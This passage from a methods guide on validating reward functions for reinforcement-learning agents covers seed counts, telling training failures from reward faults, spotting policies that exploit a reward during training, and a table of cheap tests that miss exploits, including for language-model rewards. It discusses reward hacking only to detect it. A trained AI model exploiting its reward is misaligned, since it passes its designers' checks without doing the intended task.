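5. Train two more policies with a second algorithm.
6. Watch the attempts with the highest returns, the worst failures and a random selection, from more than one camera angle and with the logged measurements at hand.

This takes about eight full runs, the same as one round of BIRD's standard search. The runs take under five hours on one GPU for HumanoidBench and 400 GPU-hours for *REvolve*'s driving task. A designer who can do only one run should use it for step 2, with the exact setup planned for the final policy. The second algorithm matters most if the reward will be reused, and someone who needs only one working policy can skip it.

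Five seeds won't reveal every unreliable reward. If a reward fails in 20% of runs, all five runs will still succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The designer should also look at each seed separately. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated their main experiments with nine seeds, they averaged the middle five and left out the two best and two worst. This is a sensible way to compare methods when results vary widely, but it would hide the failures of a reward that fails in two runs out of nine.

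When a run fails, the designer can check whether the training or the reward is at fault by scoring the failed policy and a successful one under the chosen reward. If the failed policy has the lower return, the agent didn't learn to maximise the reward, and a different algorithm or more shaping may help. If it has the higher return, the reward favours the wrong behaviour, and better training will make the problem worse.

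Evaluations during training can reveal an abrupt shift, where the return keeps rising while the task score drops. The version of the policy with the highest return then exploits the reward most, so the designer should not keep it, even though choosing the version with the highest return helped in BIRD's experiments. An earlier version may be good enough to use, but the reward needs repair before anyone trains on it for longer.

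Software can help decide which videos to watch first, but it can't replace watching them. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Given a bad policy and an acceptable one, each detector ranked the bad one as more suspicious less than 60% of the time on at least one task. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Recordings of any exploit are worth keeping, because they let the designer screen later candidates for the same fault without training.

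### Failures that cheap tests miss

| Cheap test | Failures it can't catch | Check that can reveal them |
|---|---|---|
| Screening candidates on recorded trajectories | Rewards that rank attempts correctly but are too hard to learn from; exploits that no recorded agent found | Fresh start, full length |
| Measuring the distance to a reference reward | Faults that the reference shares; rewards that are hard to learn from; errors in states missing from the sample | Fresh start, inspection of behaviour |
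| Stopping weak candidates early | Slow starters that would have won; exploits that appear late in training | Full length |
| Reusing earlier policies and data | Rewards that improve a skilled policy but can't train a new one | Fresh start, several seeds |
| Training once for many possible rewards | Penalties that the shared policy can't respond to; exploits outside its training data | Fresh start with the final algorithm |
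| Previewing a new reward for a language model | Rare exploits that training makes common; rewards that teach too slowly | Full length, inspection of answers |
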